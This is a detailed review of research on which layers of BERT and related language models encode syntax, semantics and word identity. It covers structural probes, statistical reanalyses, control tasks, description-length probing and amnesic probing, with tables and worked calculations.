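Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but did not establish why. Geometry suggests a possible reason. Suppose three words depend on the same head word. Each is one link from the head and two links from each of the others. With plain distances, the head would have to lie exactly halfway between every two of the dependents, which is impossible for three separate points. With squared distances, the dependents can sit one unit from the head in three perpendicular directions. By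 Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between any two of them is then 1 + 1 = 2, matching the two links between them.

The main measure is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of links in the correct tree that the probe recovers, ignoring their direction and type. Linking each word to the next one gives 48.9. The best baseline, an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors, reached 59.8. BERT-base did best at layer 7, with 79.8, and BERT-large reached 82.5 at layer 15 and 81.7 at layer 16. The gap between BERT and the untrained layer shows that the probe can't learn to parse from just any vectors that mix in some context.

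The relevant part of the space is also small. Accuracy stopped improving once *B* mapped the vectors to 64 or 128 dimensions, down from BERT's 768 or 1,024. A similar probe, which treats the length of a mapped vector as the word's depth in the tree, identified the root of the sentence 88.0% of the time at layer 7 of BERT-base.

A peak at layer 7 of 12 supports the view that BERT encodes syntax in its middle layers rather than its lower ones. But Hewitt and Manning tested a deliberately strict hypothesis, that a single linear map can recover all the distances in a syntax tree at once, and other forms of syntactic information could peak elsewhere. They also didn't run a comparable test for semantics, so their result can't show whether BERT encodes whole trees in lower or higher layers than semantics.

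### Building a tree from its parts

The structural probe gives one score per layer for complete trees. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines it with the expected layer to find out which parts of a tree form first. In "The concert caused a major stir", the links from the main verb "caused" to "concert" and "stir" form the macro-structure. The links inside the two noun phrases, such as the one between "major" and "stir", are micro-structures. BERT might build the phrases first and then attach them to the verb, build the verb's links first, or build both at the same time.

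The experiment used 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences annotated by a parsing program. As in the cumulative probes of Tenney, Das and Pavlick, each structural probe received a mixture of all layers up to a given one. The UUAS for each part of the tree was then used to calculate an expected layer for that part. In both sizes of BERT, and for all four common sentence patterns in the data, links to the main verb had the highest expected layer, so phrases appeared before the overall structure of the sentence. Links within a phrase tend to be shorter than links to the main verb, so some of the delay may come from the distance between the words rather than their level in the tree.

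This result helps to explain why researchers disagree about where syntax is. Recognising "a major stir" as a unit and working out what caused it are both syntax, but they become readable at different depths in BERT. The overall UUAS levelled off around the middle of the network and didn't fall in the upper layers as it had for Hewitt and Manning, because a cumulative probe can still use the layers below.

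*Derivational Probing* also links the timing to behaviour. BERT was tested on whether it preferred "the senators behind the brilliant architect avoid" to the same words with "avoids". The main verb's links formed at different layers when BERT succeeded than when it failed. However, BERT-base failed on only 16 of 1,000 such pairs, so the comparison rests on few errors.

### Word order fades as structure appears

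Word order and grammatical structure often identify the same word, so it's hard to tell which of them a probe has detected. In "the cat will sleep", "will" is both the first auxiliary verb and the auxiliary of the main clause. Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, trained probes on 40,000 artificial sentences in which the first auxiliary was always the main one. They then tested the probes on sentences like "the cat that can meow will sleep", where the first auxiliary is "can" but the main one is "will". Each probe classified one vector at a time, so it couldn't compare the positions of the auxiliaries itself.

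In BERT-base, accuracy on the new sentences rose sharply over the first four layers and was nearly perfect from layer 4 to layer 11. In almost all the errors, the probe chose the first auxiliary. The training sentences gave the probe no reason to prefer structure to word order, so the structural property must have been easier to read from the vectors.

Another set of probes predicted a token's position in its sentence, from second to ninth. Their accuracy was almost perfect at layers 1 to 3 of BERT-base but dropped sharply from layer 4 onwards, especially for later positions. Positions enter BERT only through the input embeddings, so the layers above can preserve or lose this information but can't add to it. Lin and colleagues suggest that BERT discards word order in favour of hierarchical structure.

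If so, there is a stage before syntax that the eight edge-probing tasks couldn't reveal, since none of them tested for position. The evidence that later layers encode hierarchy is mixed, though. When the task was to find the subject in "the queen bee can sting", probes on the later layers of BERT-base correctly chose "bee", but those on BERT-large did worse than chance, which Lin and colleagues couldn't explain. Both models did poorly on "the queen's bee can sting". Lin and colleagues conjecture that BERT confuses the possessive ending with the "'s" of "she's sleeping" and so treats "queen" as the subject. That would mean it relies on local cues rather than a unified structure for the whole sentence.

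### BERT's own predictions

The results from any trained probe might partly reflect what the probe itself learned. One can avoid this problem by looking at the words BERT predicts. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) masked the verb in sentences such as "the game that the guard hates is bad" and checked whether BERT gave "is" a higher score than "are". The difficult cases contain attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number. BERT-base chose the right form 97% of the time on Wikipedia sentences with one, two or four attractors, and 96% of the time on those with three.

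Meaning could help BERT with such sentences, because some nouns are implausible subjects for some verbs. Goldberg therefore also tested it on nonsense sentences, made by replacing the content words with random words of the same part of speech and inflection. BERT-base still got 83% right and BERT-large 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Goldberg tested only the final output, so these numbers don't show which layers encode syntax. But BERT makes its predictions from the top layer, so the grammatical number of the subject must still influence the vectors there. A decline in probe scores above the middle layers therefore can't mean that the syntactic information is gone.

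Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, extended this approach to every layer. They masked each of the 55,590 tokens in a collection of online reviews, one at a time, and fed each layer's vector into the output step that BERT normally applies to the last layer. They then checked whether the predicted word was the original and whether it had the same part of speech. They used Tenney, Das and Pavlick's formula to calculate expected layers from the accuracy gains between layers. Equal gains at all twelve layers would give an expected layer of 6.5.

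| Masked word | Expected layer, same part of speech | Expected layer, same word |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 3.68 | 5.22 |
| Determiners ("the", "a") | 2.16 | 3.11 |
| Pronouns | 3.91 | 6.76 |
| Verbs | 3.96 | 6.73 |
| Nouns | 3.98 | 7.53 |
| Proper nouns | 6.68 | 8.05 |

Aoyama and Schneider take the first row as confirmation that syntax is concentrated in lower layers and semantics is spread over the network. The overall order agrees with this, but an exact match is a weak measure of semantics because guessing the original word requires grammar as well as meaning. An exact match also nearly always has the same part of speech as the original word, so it is unsurprising that the easier criterion, matching the part of speech, is met first.

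The expected layer for a proper noun's part of speech is more than twice as high as that for a determiner's exact identity. English has few determiners and many names, and Aoyama and Schneider suggest that the number of plausible candidates influences how deep in the network BERT settles on a word. Pronouns are an exception, because there are few of them but BERT predicts them late. It predicts object pronouns such as "us" (expected layer 8.19) later than subject pronouns such as "we" (6.34). In one review, where a realtor's knowledge "made us feel secure", BERT's top guess for "us" was "to" at layer 3 and "him" at layer 6, and did not become "us" until layer 11.

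The method adds no parameters, but it relies on an output step that was trained only on the last layer. A wrong prediction from layer 3 may mean that the information is missing there, or only that layer 3 stores it in a format the output step can't use. The second possibility would raise all the expected layers.

### Word meaning starts low

Semantics also includes the meaning of individual words, for instance that "film" and "movie" are near-synonyms, but none of these experiments tests where BERT represents it. Vulić and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, using word-type vectors, which represent a word in general rather than one occurrence of it. They found that lexical information concentrates in the lower layers, according to the summary in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025). The depth depends on the measurement here too. When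 Vulić and colleagues compared word-type vectors across languages, the similarity was highest in layers 5 to 8.

A low position makes sense for this kind of meaning, since even the context-free input embeddings can represent what "film" usually means. Choosing between the senses of an ambiguous word requires context. Rogers and colleagues cite evidence that BERT's vectors form clusters for different word senses, and that the vectors of one word differ more from sentence to sentence in later layers. A word's general meaning and its meaning in a particular sentence may therefore be easiest to extract at different depths, though both are lexical semantics.

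Rogers and colleagues report in a footnote that Voita and colleagues found a loss and recovery of word identity in models trained on masked words. Early layers take up context and lose information about the token's identity, which later layers then recreate. This is plausible because BERT has to predict a specific word at the end. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar loss and partial recovery in newer models, and warns against treating depth as a smooth progression from words to meanings.

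Semantic tasks therefore span almost the entire network. General word meaning is available near the bottom, semantic tags peak at layer 6 of BERT-base, semantic dependencies at 8 or 9, and coreference at 11. These tasks seem to differ in how much of the surrounding text they require and where in the text it lies. A semantic tag often follows from the word and its neighbours, while resolving a pronoun may require a name from several clauses earlier. The need for context would also explain why finding a syntactic link comes so much later in the network than naming one. It fits these results better than the division between syntax and semantics does, though nobody designed the experiments to compare the two explanations.

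### Lower, middle, or below semantics

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles published up to July 2025 on syntax in Transformer language models. Of the probing studies, 56 report where in the network syntactic information is strongest, most often in the middle layers. BERT and its variants account for 58% of all the results in the review.

Graichen and colleagues point out that these studies usually say the middle layers encode syntax more strongly than the other layers, not that they alone encode it. They add that the boundary between "middle" and "upper" is somewhat subjective. Layer 16 of BERT-large, where Hewitt and Manning found one of their two best results, is two thirds of the way up and could count as either. A tally of studies can't correct for such differences in wording. It also can't show whether syntax comes before semantics,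 because the review collected only studies of syntax.

"Lower" and "middle" are still fairly easy to reconcile. Syntactic scores rise fastest in the first few layers and peak around or slightly above the middle, so a measure based on gains places syntax lower than one based on peaks. The original claim also placed syntax lower only relative to higher-level tasks such as coreference. In the linear probes on BERT-large, most syntactic tasks peak between layers 13 and 17 and coreference peaks at layer 21, so syntax is both in the middle and below coreference.

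The claim that semantics comes later has weaker support. Liu and colleagues tested syntactic and semantic dependencies with the same kind of probe and the same format of word pairs. In BERT-base, the probe labels both kinds of dependency best at layer 8. In BERT-large, semantic labeling peaks at layer 15 and syntactic labeling at layer 16 or 17, depending on the dataset. These gaps are too small to show that semantics comes first, but they give no sign that it comes later. Given these results and the early appearance of semantic tags and word meanings, coreference is the main remaining case in which a semantic task clearly peaks in a later layer than syntax.

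## Does the order survive statistical tests and stricter probes?

Most of the researchers discussed so far compared layer numbers by eye. Niu and colleagues instead ran statistical tests on two influential results from 2019. One was the order of tasks in Tenney, Das and Pavlick's paper. The other, from a study at the same conference, was a division of BERT into three levels, with surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top.

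### Ten tasks about whole sentences

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, probed every layer of BERT-base on ten sentence-level tasks from an existing benchmark. The probe received only the vector of the CLS token, which isn't a word, so the probe could predict the tense of the main verb, for example, only if that information had reached CLS. They repeated the tests on an untrained BERT with random weights.

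| Group | What the probe must detect | Best layer | Score there | Score at layer 12 | Lead over untrained BERT at best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 | 3.9 |
| Surface | Presence of a target word | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 | 69.6 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the parse tree | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 | 13.0 |
| Syntactic | Sequence of top-level phrases | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 | 39.5 |
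| Syntactic | Two swapped neighbouring words | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 37.1 |
| Semantic | Tense of the main verb | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 28.0 |
| Semantic | Number of the subject | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 | 21.9 |
| Semantic | Number of the object | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 | 21.1 |
| Semantic | A randomly replaced noun or verb | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 15.3 |
| Semantic | Two swapped clauses | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 28.9 |

The surface tasks do peak at lower layers than the syntactic and semantic ones. BERT also seems to lose some surface information in training, since at layer 12 the untrained model predicts sentence length 21.4 points better than the trained one. But four of the five semantic tasks peak between layers 6 and 9, the same range as the three syntactic tasks. Only the replaced-word task supports the idea that semantics is encoded in the top layers.

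Many of the peaks are also very shallow. The tense score stays between 89.5 and 90.0 from layer 5 to layer 12, so its "best layer" could easily have been another one. The lead over the untrained model, however, is largest at layer 9 for five tasks: top-level phrases (tied with layer 10), swapped words, tense, subject number and swapped clauses. The first two are syntactic and the other three semantic.

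Jawahar and colleagues ran two further tests of syntax, which gave their best results at very different layers. In one, they grouped the vectors of short phrases into clusters and checked how well the clusters matched phrase types such as noun phrase and verb phrase. The match was best at layer 1 and about half as good from layer 6 upwards. In the other, a probe predicted whether a masked verb was singular or plural. It did best at layer 8 with up to two misleading nouns between subject and verb, and at layer 9 with three or four.

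### The rank correlation by hand

To test the three-level claim, Niu and colleagues numbered the groups 1 (surface), 2 (syntactic) and 3 (semantic), and correlated each task's group number with its best layer. They used Kendall's τ, which depends only on order and is computed by comparing every pair of tasks. A pair is concordant if the task from the higher-numbered group also has the higher best layer, and discordant if the order is reversed.

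Without the surface tasks, there are three syntactic and five semantic tasks, which make 15 pairs. The best layers are in brackets.

| | Subject number (6) | Object number (7) | Tense (9) | Swapped clauses (9) | Replaced word (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tree depth (6)** | tied | concordant | concordant | concordant | concordant |
| **Top-level phrases (7)** | discordant | tied | concordant | concordant | concordant |
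| **Swapped words (9)** | discordant | discordant | tied | tied | concordant |

That gives 8 concordant pairs, 3 discordant and 4 tied. The version of τ that allows for ties is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{P_g \, P_\ell}}$$

where *C* and *D* are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, $P_g$ is the number of pairs from different groups and $P_\ell$ the number with different best layers. Eight tasks form 28 pairs altogether. Of these, 15 come from different groups, and 23 have different best layers, because one pair shares layer 6, one shares layer 7 and three share layer 9. So

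$$\tau = \frac{8 - 3}{\sqrt{15 \times 23}} = \frac{5}{18.57} \approx 0.269$$

With the surface tasks included, the result is 0.596. Both surface tasks peak below all eight others, which adds 16 concordant pairs and no discordant ones:

$$\tau = \frac{24 - 3}{\sqrt{31 \times 40}} = \frac{21}{35.21} \approx 0.596$$

Two thirds of the concordant pairs thus come from the surface tasks, which don't bear on whether syntax precedes semantics. The correlation of 0.269 between the other eight tasks is weak evidence, because 20 of the 56 ways to pick three of them and call them syntactic would produce a correlation at least this high. Niu and colleagues also tried giving each task a layer of its own, chosen to maximise the product of all the scores. The correlation between the syntactic and semantic tasks then fell to 0.049.

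The result also depends on how the tasks are classified. A reviewer objected that tense and the number of the subject or object are arguably syntactic or morphological properties, and Niu and colleagues agreed. Moving those three tasks to the syntactic group leaves no discordant pairs and raises τ to 0.60. This fits the three-level claim, but only two semantic tasks remain, and 3 of the 28 possible choices of two tasks would do as well. Both remaining tasks also test whether someone has altered the sentence, which is an odd way to measure meaning. Ten tasks are too few to settle the question when the classification of three of them is in doubt.

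The data for subject number, one of the disputed tasks, also has labelling errors. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, found so many that they left the data out of their analysis.

### Can one average layer numbers?

For Tenney, Das and Pavlick's eight tasks, the pipeline order correlates far better with the expected layer (0.933, *p* = 0.0005) than with the centre of gravity (0.319, *p* = 0.44). With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.8, so it doesn't establish that there is no order.

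Niu and colleagues argue that it is a statistical fallacy to average layer numbers, as the better-performing measure does. They say the numbers are ordinal, meaning that they give the order of the layers but don't show that the step from layer 2 to 3 equals the step from 20 to 21.

Suppose, for example, that task A makes all its gains at layer 5, while task B makes half at layer 1 and half at layer 10. Their expected layers are 5 and 5.5, so B comes later. But if the layers between 5 and 10 do little, layer 10 might count as only 8 on a scale of real progress. B's average would then drop to 4.5, putting B before A even though the layers are still in the same order. Such reversals can only happen when one task's gains are more widely spread than the other's, as the gains of semantic tasks are in BERT compared with those of syntactic tasks.

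The objection is too strong if we read the expected layer as a count. We can average the number of layers a probe needs to get an example right, just as we can average the floors at which people leave a lift. But a task with an expected layer of 10 doesn't necessarily require twice as much processing as one with an expected layer of 5, nor is it necessarily more abstract.

To avoid averages, Niu and colleagues ranked the 24 layers of BERT-large by the gain each brings to a task and correlated the ranks with depth. A value of 1 would mean that the gains shrink with every layer. Part of speech had the highest value, 0.66, and relation classification the lowest, 0.26. Coreference (0.43) and constituents (0.41) had similar values, which is odd because the claimed order puts them at opposite ends. Across all eight tasks, the values still correlate with the tasks' order in the pipeline at −0.79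 (*p* = 0.02), so gains tend to decline less steadily with depth for later tasks.

The unevenness of each task's gains across the layers matched the pipeline order even better, with a correlation of −0.87. Niu and colleagues therefore propose that BERT might instead contain parallel stripes of surface, syntactic and semantic information running through the whole stack, with the semantic stripe more evenly distributed. An even spread produces a late average layer even if there is no stage at which semantics begins. They point out that the largest single gain is at layer 1 for six of the eight tasks and within the first four layers for the other two.

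### A probe that looks for places

Tenney, Das and Pavlick learned one set of layer weights per task and applied it to every sentence. Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc that can choose different layers, and different tokens, for each sentence. It works in three steps:

1. At each layer, a small recurrent network reads the vectors of all the tokens and gives each token a weight. The weighted sum is one vector for that layer.
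2. A second set of weights, computed afresh for each sentence, combines the layer vectors into one.
3. A classifier predicts the label from the result.

These weights belong to the probe, not to BERT's own attention heads. They form a grid of layers and tokens that shows where the probe got useful information.

They trained GridLoc on the same ten tasks with 20 random seeds (different starting values for the probe) and recorded the results after each of 30 passes through the training data. Across all runs, the correlation between the three groups and the favoured layer was 0.503, but it fell to 0.134 without the surface tasks. Using many runs averages out the noise from training, but with only ten tasks, we still can't tell whether those tasks represent syntax and semantics well.

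The favoured layer varied a lot from sentence to sentence. Its standard deviation was 2.4 layers for tense and above one layer for six of the ten tasks. This spread also depended on the seed. For swapped words, one seed gave a standard deviation of 2.2 layers, with a cluster of sentences at layer 12, while another gave 0.8 and no such cluster.

The favoured tokens were far more stable. For nearly every sentence, the probe concentrated on the same token at every layer, and that token made linguistic sense. It was the verb or a word piece such as "-ed" for tense, the conjunction for swapped clauses, and the CLS token for sentence length. Mohebbi and colleagues got a similar result by averaging the vectors of all the tokens except CLS and using gradients to measure how much each token contributed to the probe's answer. When they swapped two neighbouring words, the contributions of those two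 rose sharply. For sentence length, the full stop and SEP carried most of the information in the higher layers.

Tree depth was the exception in GridLoc. On that task, the probe weighted prepositions most around layer 3 on average, verbs around layer 5 and nouns around layer 7. If BERT worked like a pipeline, these part-of-speech distinctions should all belong to one early stage.

Some of the instability may be compatible with the original claim. Skip connections copy information upwards, so if tense is equally readable at layers 6 and 10, which layer a probe uses depends on the random seed. This weakens the claim that tense is located *at* layer 6, but it doesn't rule out an order in which information first becomes readable, because GridLoc always has access to all the layers.

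The reanalysis refutes the strict version of the claim, in which syntax and semantics occupy separate bands of layers. Jawahar and colleagues' scores didn't show that separation either. Surface features are still found in the lower layers, and the correlation between expected layer and pipeline order is still high, although the parallel-stripes reading would also explain that correlation. Niu and colleagues call the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive" but agree that BERT's structure has a linguistic basis.

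### Probes that memorise words

Statistical tests can't correct misleading probe scores. A probe may score well because it has learned the task from its training data, using the vectors only to identify each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Every word in the vocabulary gets a random part-of-speech label, so "cat" might always be labelled a preposition and "ran" always a number. Because the labels are random, a probe can only succeed at this control task by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

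On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real labels by only a tenth of a point.

Part-of-speech probes do slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6% for the linear probe), but selectivity is higher on the second, at 31.4, so the first layer's higher accuracy may not mean that it represents part of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identities are easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses them as a shortcut. BERT's lower layers are also closer to the words, so the same shortcut could make part of speech appear to be encoded in a lower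 layer than it is. The expected layer should be less affected, because it counts only improvements over layer 0, where word identity is already available.

Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probing needs controlled baselines, but points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe was the least selective on control tasks, but another test suggested the opposite. Researchers still use the idea, sometimes with a different kind of random label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns control labels by position in a chain of reasoning, to check that probes on two newer language models detect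 more than position.

A probe can also do well on many edge-probing datasets by memorising words. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 of these datasets and calculated how many test items could be answered correctly by looking up the same words in the training data. In the datasets that Tenney, Das and Pavlick used, the share was 98% for part of speech, 71% for entity types, 45% for constituents, 38% for dependencies, 37% for coreference, 32% for semantic roles and 3% for relations. Apart from entity types, this is close to the pipeline order. The tasks that come early in BERT are therefore also the ones most easily solved from the words alone, which is another reason to doubt that the order reflects levels of language.

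Removing the memorisable items separated trained from untrained models. On the remaining part-of-speech items, a linear probe scored 81.6% with BERT and 17.4% with an untrained copy. For semantic roles, the scores were 67.8% and 44.5%. BERT's vectors evidently contain grammatical information that a probe can't get from memory. The gap was much smaller for finding dependencies, as opposed to naming them, with scores of 66.5% for BERT and 62.7% for the untrained model. Ray Choudhury and Kalra used only the top layer, so we can't tell from their results whether the order of the tasks would change on the filtered data.

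### Counting the effort as well as the score

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with description length, a measure that penalises memorisation. Suppose Alice and Bob both have BERT's vectors for some text, but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the fewest bits she needs to send Bob the labels. The easier the labels are to predict from the vectors, the fewer bits she needs.

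In the simpler of their two methods, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob knows nothing at first, so each label in the first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. A correct label to which the probe gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs three. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all *n* labels have arrived:

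$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j=m+1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j}$$

Here *m* is the number of labels in the first block, and $q_j$ is the probability that the most recently trained probe gave to the correct label of item *j*. A probe that learns the rule from a few examples gives a short code. Mistakes add many bits to the code, so a probe that makes them while memorising thousands of words gives a longer one, even if its final accuracy is excellent.

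A probe on ELMo's input embeddings scored higher on random labels than on real parts of speech, 96.3% against 93.7%, but the random labels took 302 kilobits to describe and the real ones 173. Description length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, accuracy was higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.48% against 97.31%, and with another it was lower, 97.38% against 97.48%. By description length, the first layer was clearly better every time. The higher selectivity that Hewitt and Liang found on the second layer therefore doesn't mean that part of speech is easier to extract there.

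Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that such measures are necessary, because ordinary probes can distinguish trained from untrained models once the memorisable items are removed. The greater stability of these measures still seems useful for ranking the layers of one model, where accuracies often differ by a few tenths of a point.

### BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA

Fayyaz and colleagues measured description length for each layer of BERT to avoid relying on mixing weights, which partly reflect the length of the vectors. An earlier study had concluded from such weights that XLNet relies heavily on its input embeddings for coreference, but the embedding layer performed worst on that task when each layer was probed separately. Rescaling all vectors to the same length before mixing them would also remove the effect of vector length.

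They compared three models of the same size. BERT learns to fill gaps in text, XLNet to predict words in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA to spot words that a smaller model has replaced. Their score is compression, the number of bits needed to encode the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. BERT's best score for dependencies is 15.25. There are 49 possible labels, so guessing takes 5.6 bits per label, and the probe reduces this to about 0.37 bits.

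The table shows the layer with the best compression for each task. For BERT, it also gives the first layer to reach half of the total improvement over layer 0, calculated from the published scores.

| Task | BERT: half of the improvement | BERT: best layer | XLNet: best layer | ELECTRA: best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Semantic roles | 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Entity type | 3 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
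| Relations | 4 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Coreference | 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

By this stricter measure, syntax doesn't generally come before semantics in BERT. Semantic roles peak one layer below dependencies, and half the improvement on each has occurred by layer 3. This gap means little, because semantic roles compress almost equally well at layers 7 and 8. Coreference does come later, and relations somewhat later. In XLNet, two semantic tasks peak before the only syntactic one.

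Fayyaz and colleagues summarise each model by a centre of gravity, the average layer weighted by compression. They conclude that XLNet concentrates linguistic knowledge in earlier layers than BERT, and ELECTRA in deeper ones. The averages are less useful for ordering the tasks. In BERT they are 6.5 for dependencies, 6.3 for semantic roles and 6.5 for coreference, all close to the 6 that a flat profile over layers 0 to 12 would give. Compression never falls to zero, so every layer counts towards the average and together they pull it towards the middle.

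The models differ mostly in their top layers. At layer 12, compression for dependencies is 13.6 in ELECTRA, 11.1 in BERT and 7.3 in XLNet. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect the training task is responsible. BERT and XLNet must recover particular words, and their last layers may discard grammatical information to do so. ELECTRA must judge whether a word fits its context, which requires keeping that information. If they are right, the layer where a probe score peaks depends partly on what the model has to output, as well as on how complex the linguistic property is.

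### What each layer adds to the one below

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that peaks answer the wrong question. In a real pipeline, the part-of-speech tagger belongs at the step that adds the tags, however long later programs keep them. So they measured how much each layer improves on the layer directly below it:

$$\mathrm{gain}_i = \mathrm{Acc}([l_i;\, l_{i-1}]) - \mathrm{Acc}(l_{i-1})$$

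The first term is the accuracy of a probe that receives the vectors of layers *i* and *i* − 1 joined end to end. Because the probe sees both layers, information dropped since layer *i* − 1 doesn't lower layer *i*'s score for new information.

They chose two pairs of tasks in which one task should clearly be harder than the other. The first pair was tagging words used as their most frequent part of speech and tagging words used as a less frequent one, such as "still" in "a still from the film". The second was finding a word's syntactic head and finding the head of that head (the word's "grandparent"). The two tasks in each pair have the same format, which avoids comparing, say, tagging with coreference.

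In English BERT-base, ordinary accuracy peaked in the expected order, at layer 4 for usual tags and 7 for unusual ones, and at layer 5 for heads and 6 for grandparents. But the largest gain was at layer 1 for all four tasks. Kunz and Kuhlmann also added up each layer's share of the total gain. Averaged over BERT models for seven languages, the first two layers contributed more of the gain for heads (47%) than for grandparents (40%), as expected. For tags the order was reversed, with a larger share for unusual tags (62%) than for usual ones (54%).

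The reversal makes some sense because embeddings already reveal a word's usual tag, so words with unusual tags have more to gain from context. A neighbouring word such as "a" may be enough, and layer 1 is the first layer where BERT can use any context. Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the features which help most with these tasks are surprisingly shallow, even for grandparents.

Only one of these rankings held in all seven models: accuracy peaked at a higher layer for unusual tags than for usual ones. Accuracy on usual tags peaked at layer 2 in the Turkish model and layer 6 in the German one, and for unusual tags the peaks ranged from layer 4 to layer 11. The models differ in training data and other details as well as in language, so these results don't show that grammar caused the variation. But all seven have twelve layers and BERT's basic design, so those features alone don't determine the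 layer at which even part of speech is easiest to read.

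## Does BERT use the information that probes find in a layer?

As Belinkov warned, a good probe score doesn't show that a model uses the probed property for its own predictions. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 147 studies of syntax that used probes, so this limitation affects much of the evidence about where models encode grammar. Some researchers have tried to test whether BERT uses a property by altering its vectors at a chosen layer and measuring how its predictions change.

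### A probe can succeed on a useless feature

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built a task with one feature they knew was useless. A recurrent network received two strings of letters, such as "b" and "bab", and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. As the useless feature, the researchers inserted the letter "c" somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. A probe trained on the network's vectors could still detect the "c" well above chance. When they gave the network smaller vectors, the probe did worse, but the network did the task as well as before. Spare capacity may be one reason networks keep information they don't need.

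They found the same with real sentences. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not affect the answer. A probe recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training pairs had mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the networks' pre-trained word vectors. Both scores were about 63% when the networks started with random vectors instead.

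Information about almost any grammatical property could help BERT predict missing words. But BERT might use that information at only one layer, while the skip connections just carry it through the others.

### Erasing a property from the vectors

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed a test in *Amnesic Probing*. If BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words, erasing part-of-speech information from its vectors should make its predictions worse.

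Take a property with two values, such as singular and plural. A linear probe for it has a single list of weights θ, so it responds to only one direction in the space of possible vectors *h*. One can delete that direction with a projection:

$$h' = P h \qquad\qquad P = I - \frac{\theta\,\theta^{\top}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If θ = (1, 1) and *h* = (3, 1), the projection subtracts 2 from each number and gives *h*′ = (1, −1). The probe's weighted sum is now 1 − 1 = 0. The sum is 0 for every projected vector, so the probe can no longer separate them.

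One projection is rarely enough to remove a property from a representation. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of a model that stores a property *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*). If the probe reads only the first number, the projection leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the property perfectly from the second number. Jiang deleted single probe directions from small models trained on tasks such as counting brackets, and a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case.

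Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure. They trained a new probe on the projected vectors, deleted its direction as well, and continued until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label:

$$h^{(k)} = P_k \cdots P_2\, P_1\, h$$

This method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A probe for a property with many labels has one direction per label, so each round can delete as many directions as there are labels. With twelve coarse part-of-speech labels, 20 rounds deleted up to 240 of the 768 directions in BERT-base's vectors.

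Deleting so many directions could harm predictions regardless of what they contained, so Elazar and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the second, they added the correct labels back to the erased vectors and retrained the output step, to check whether losing the property could explain the damage.

They first erased properties at the top layer, just before BERT turns its vectors into words. The table shows their results for masked words as percentages.

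| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Words predicted before | After random deletion | After targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 820 | 71.2 | 11.4 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Fine parts of speech | 675 | 78.3 | 13.2 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 240 | 84.4 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Entity types | 95 | 90.7 | 86.1 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
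| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2 | 58.5 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

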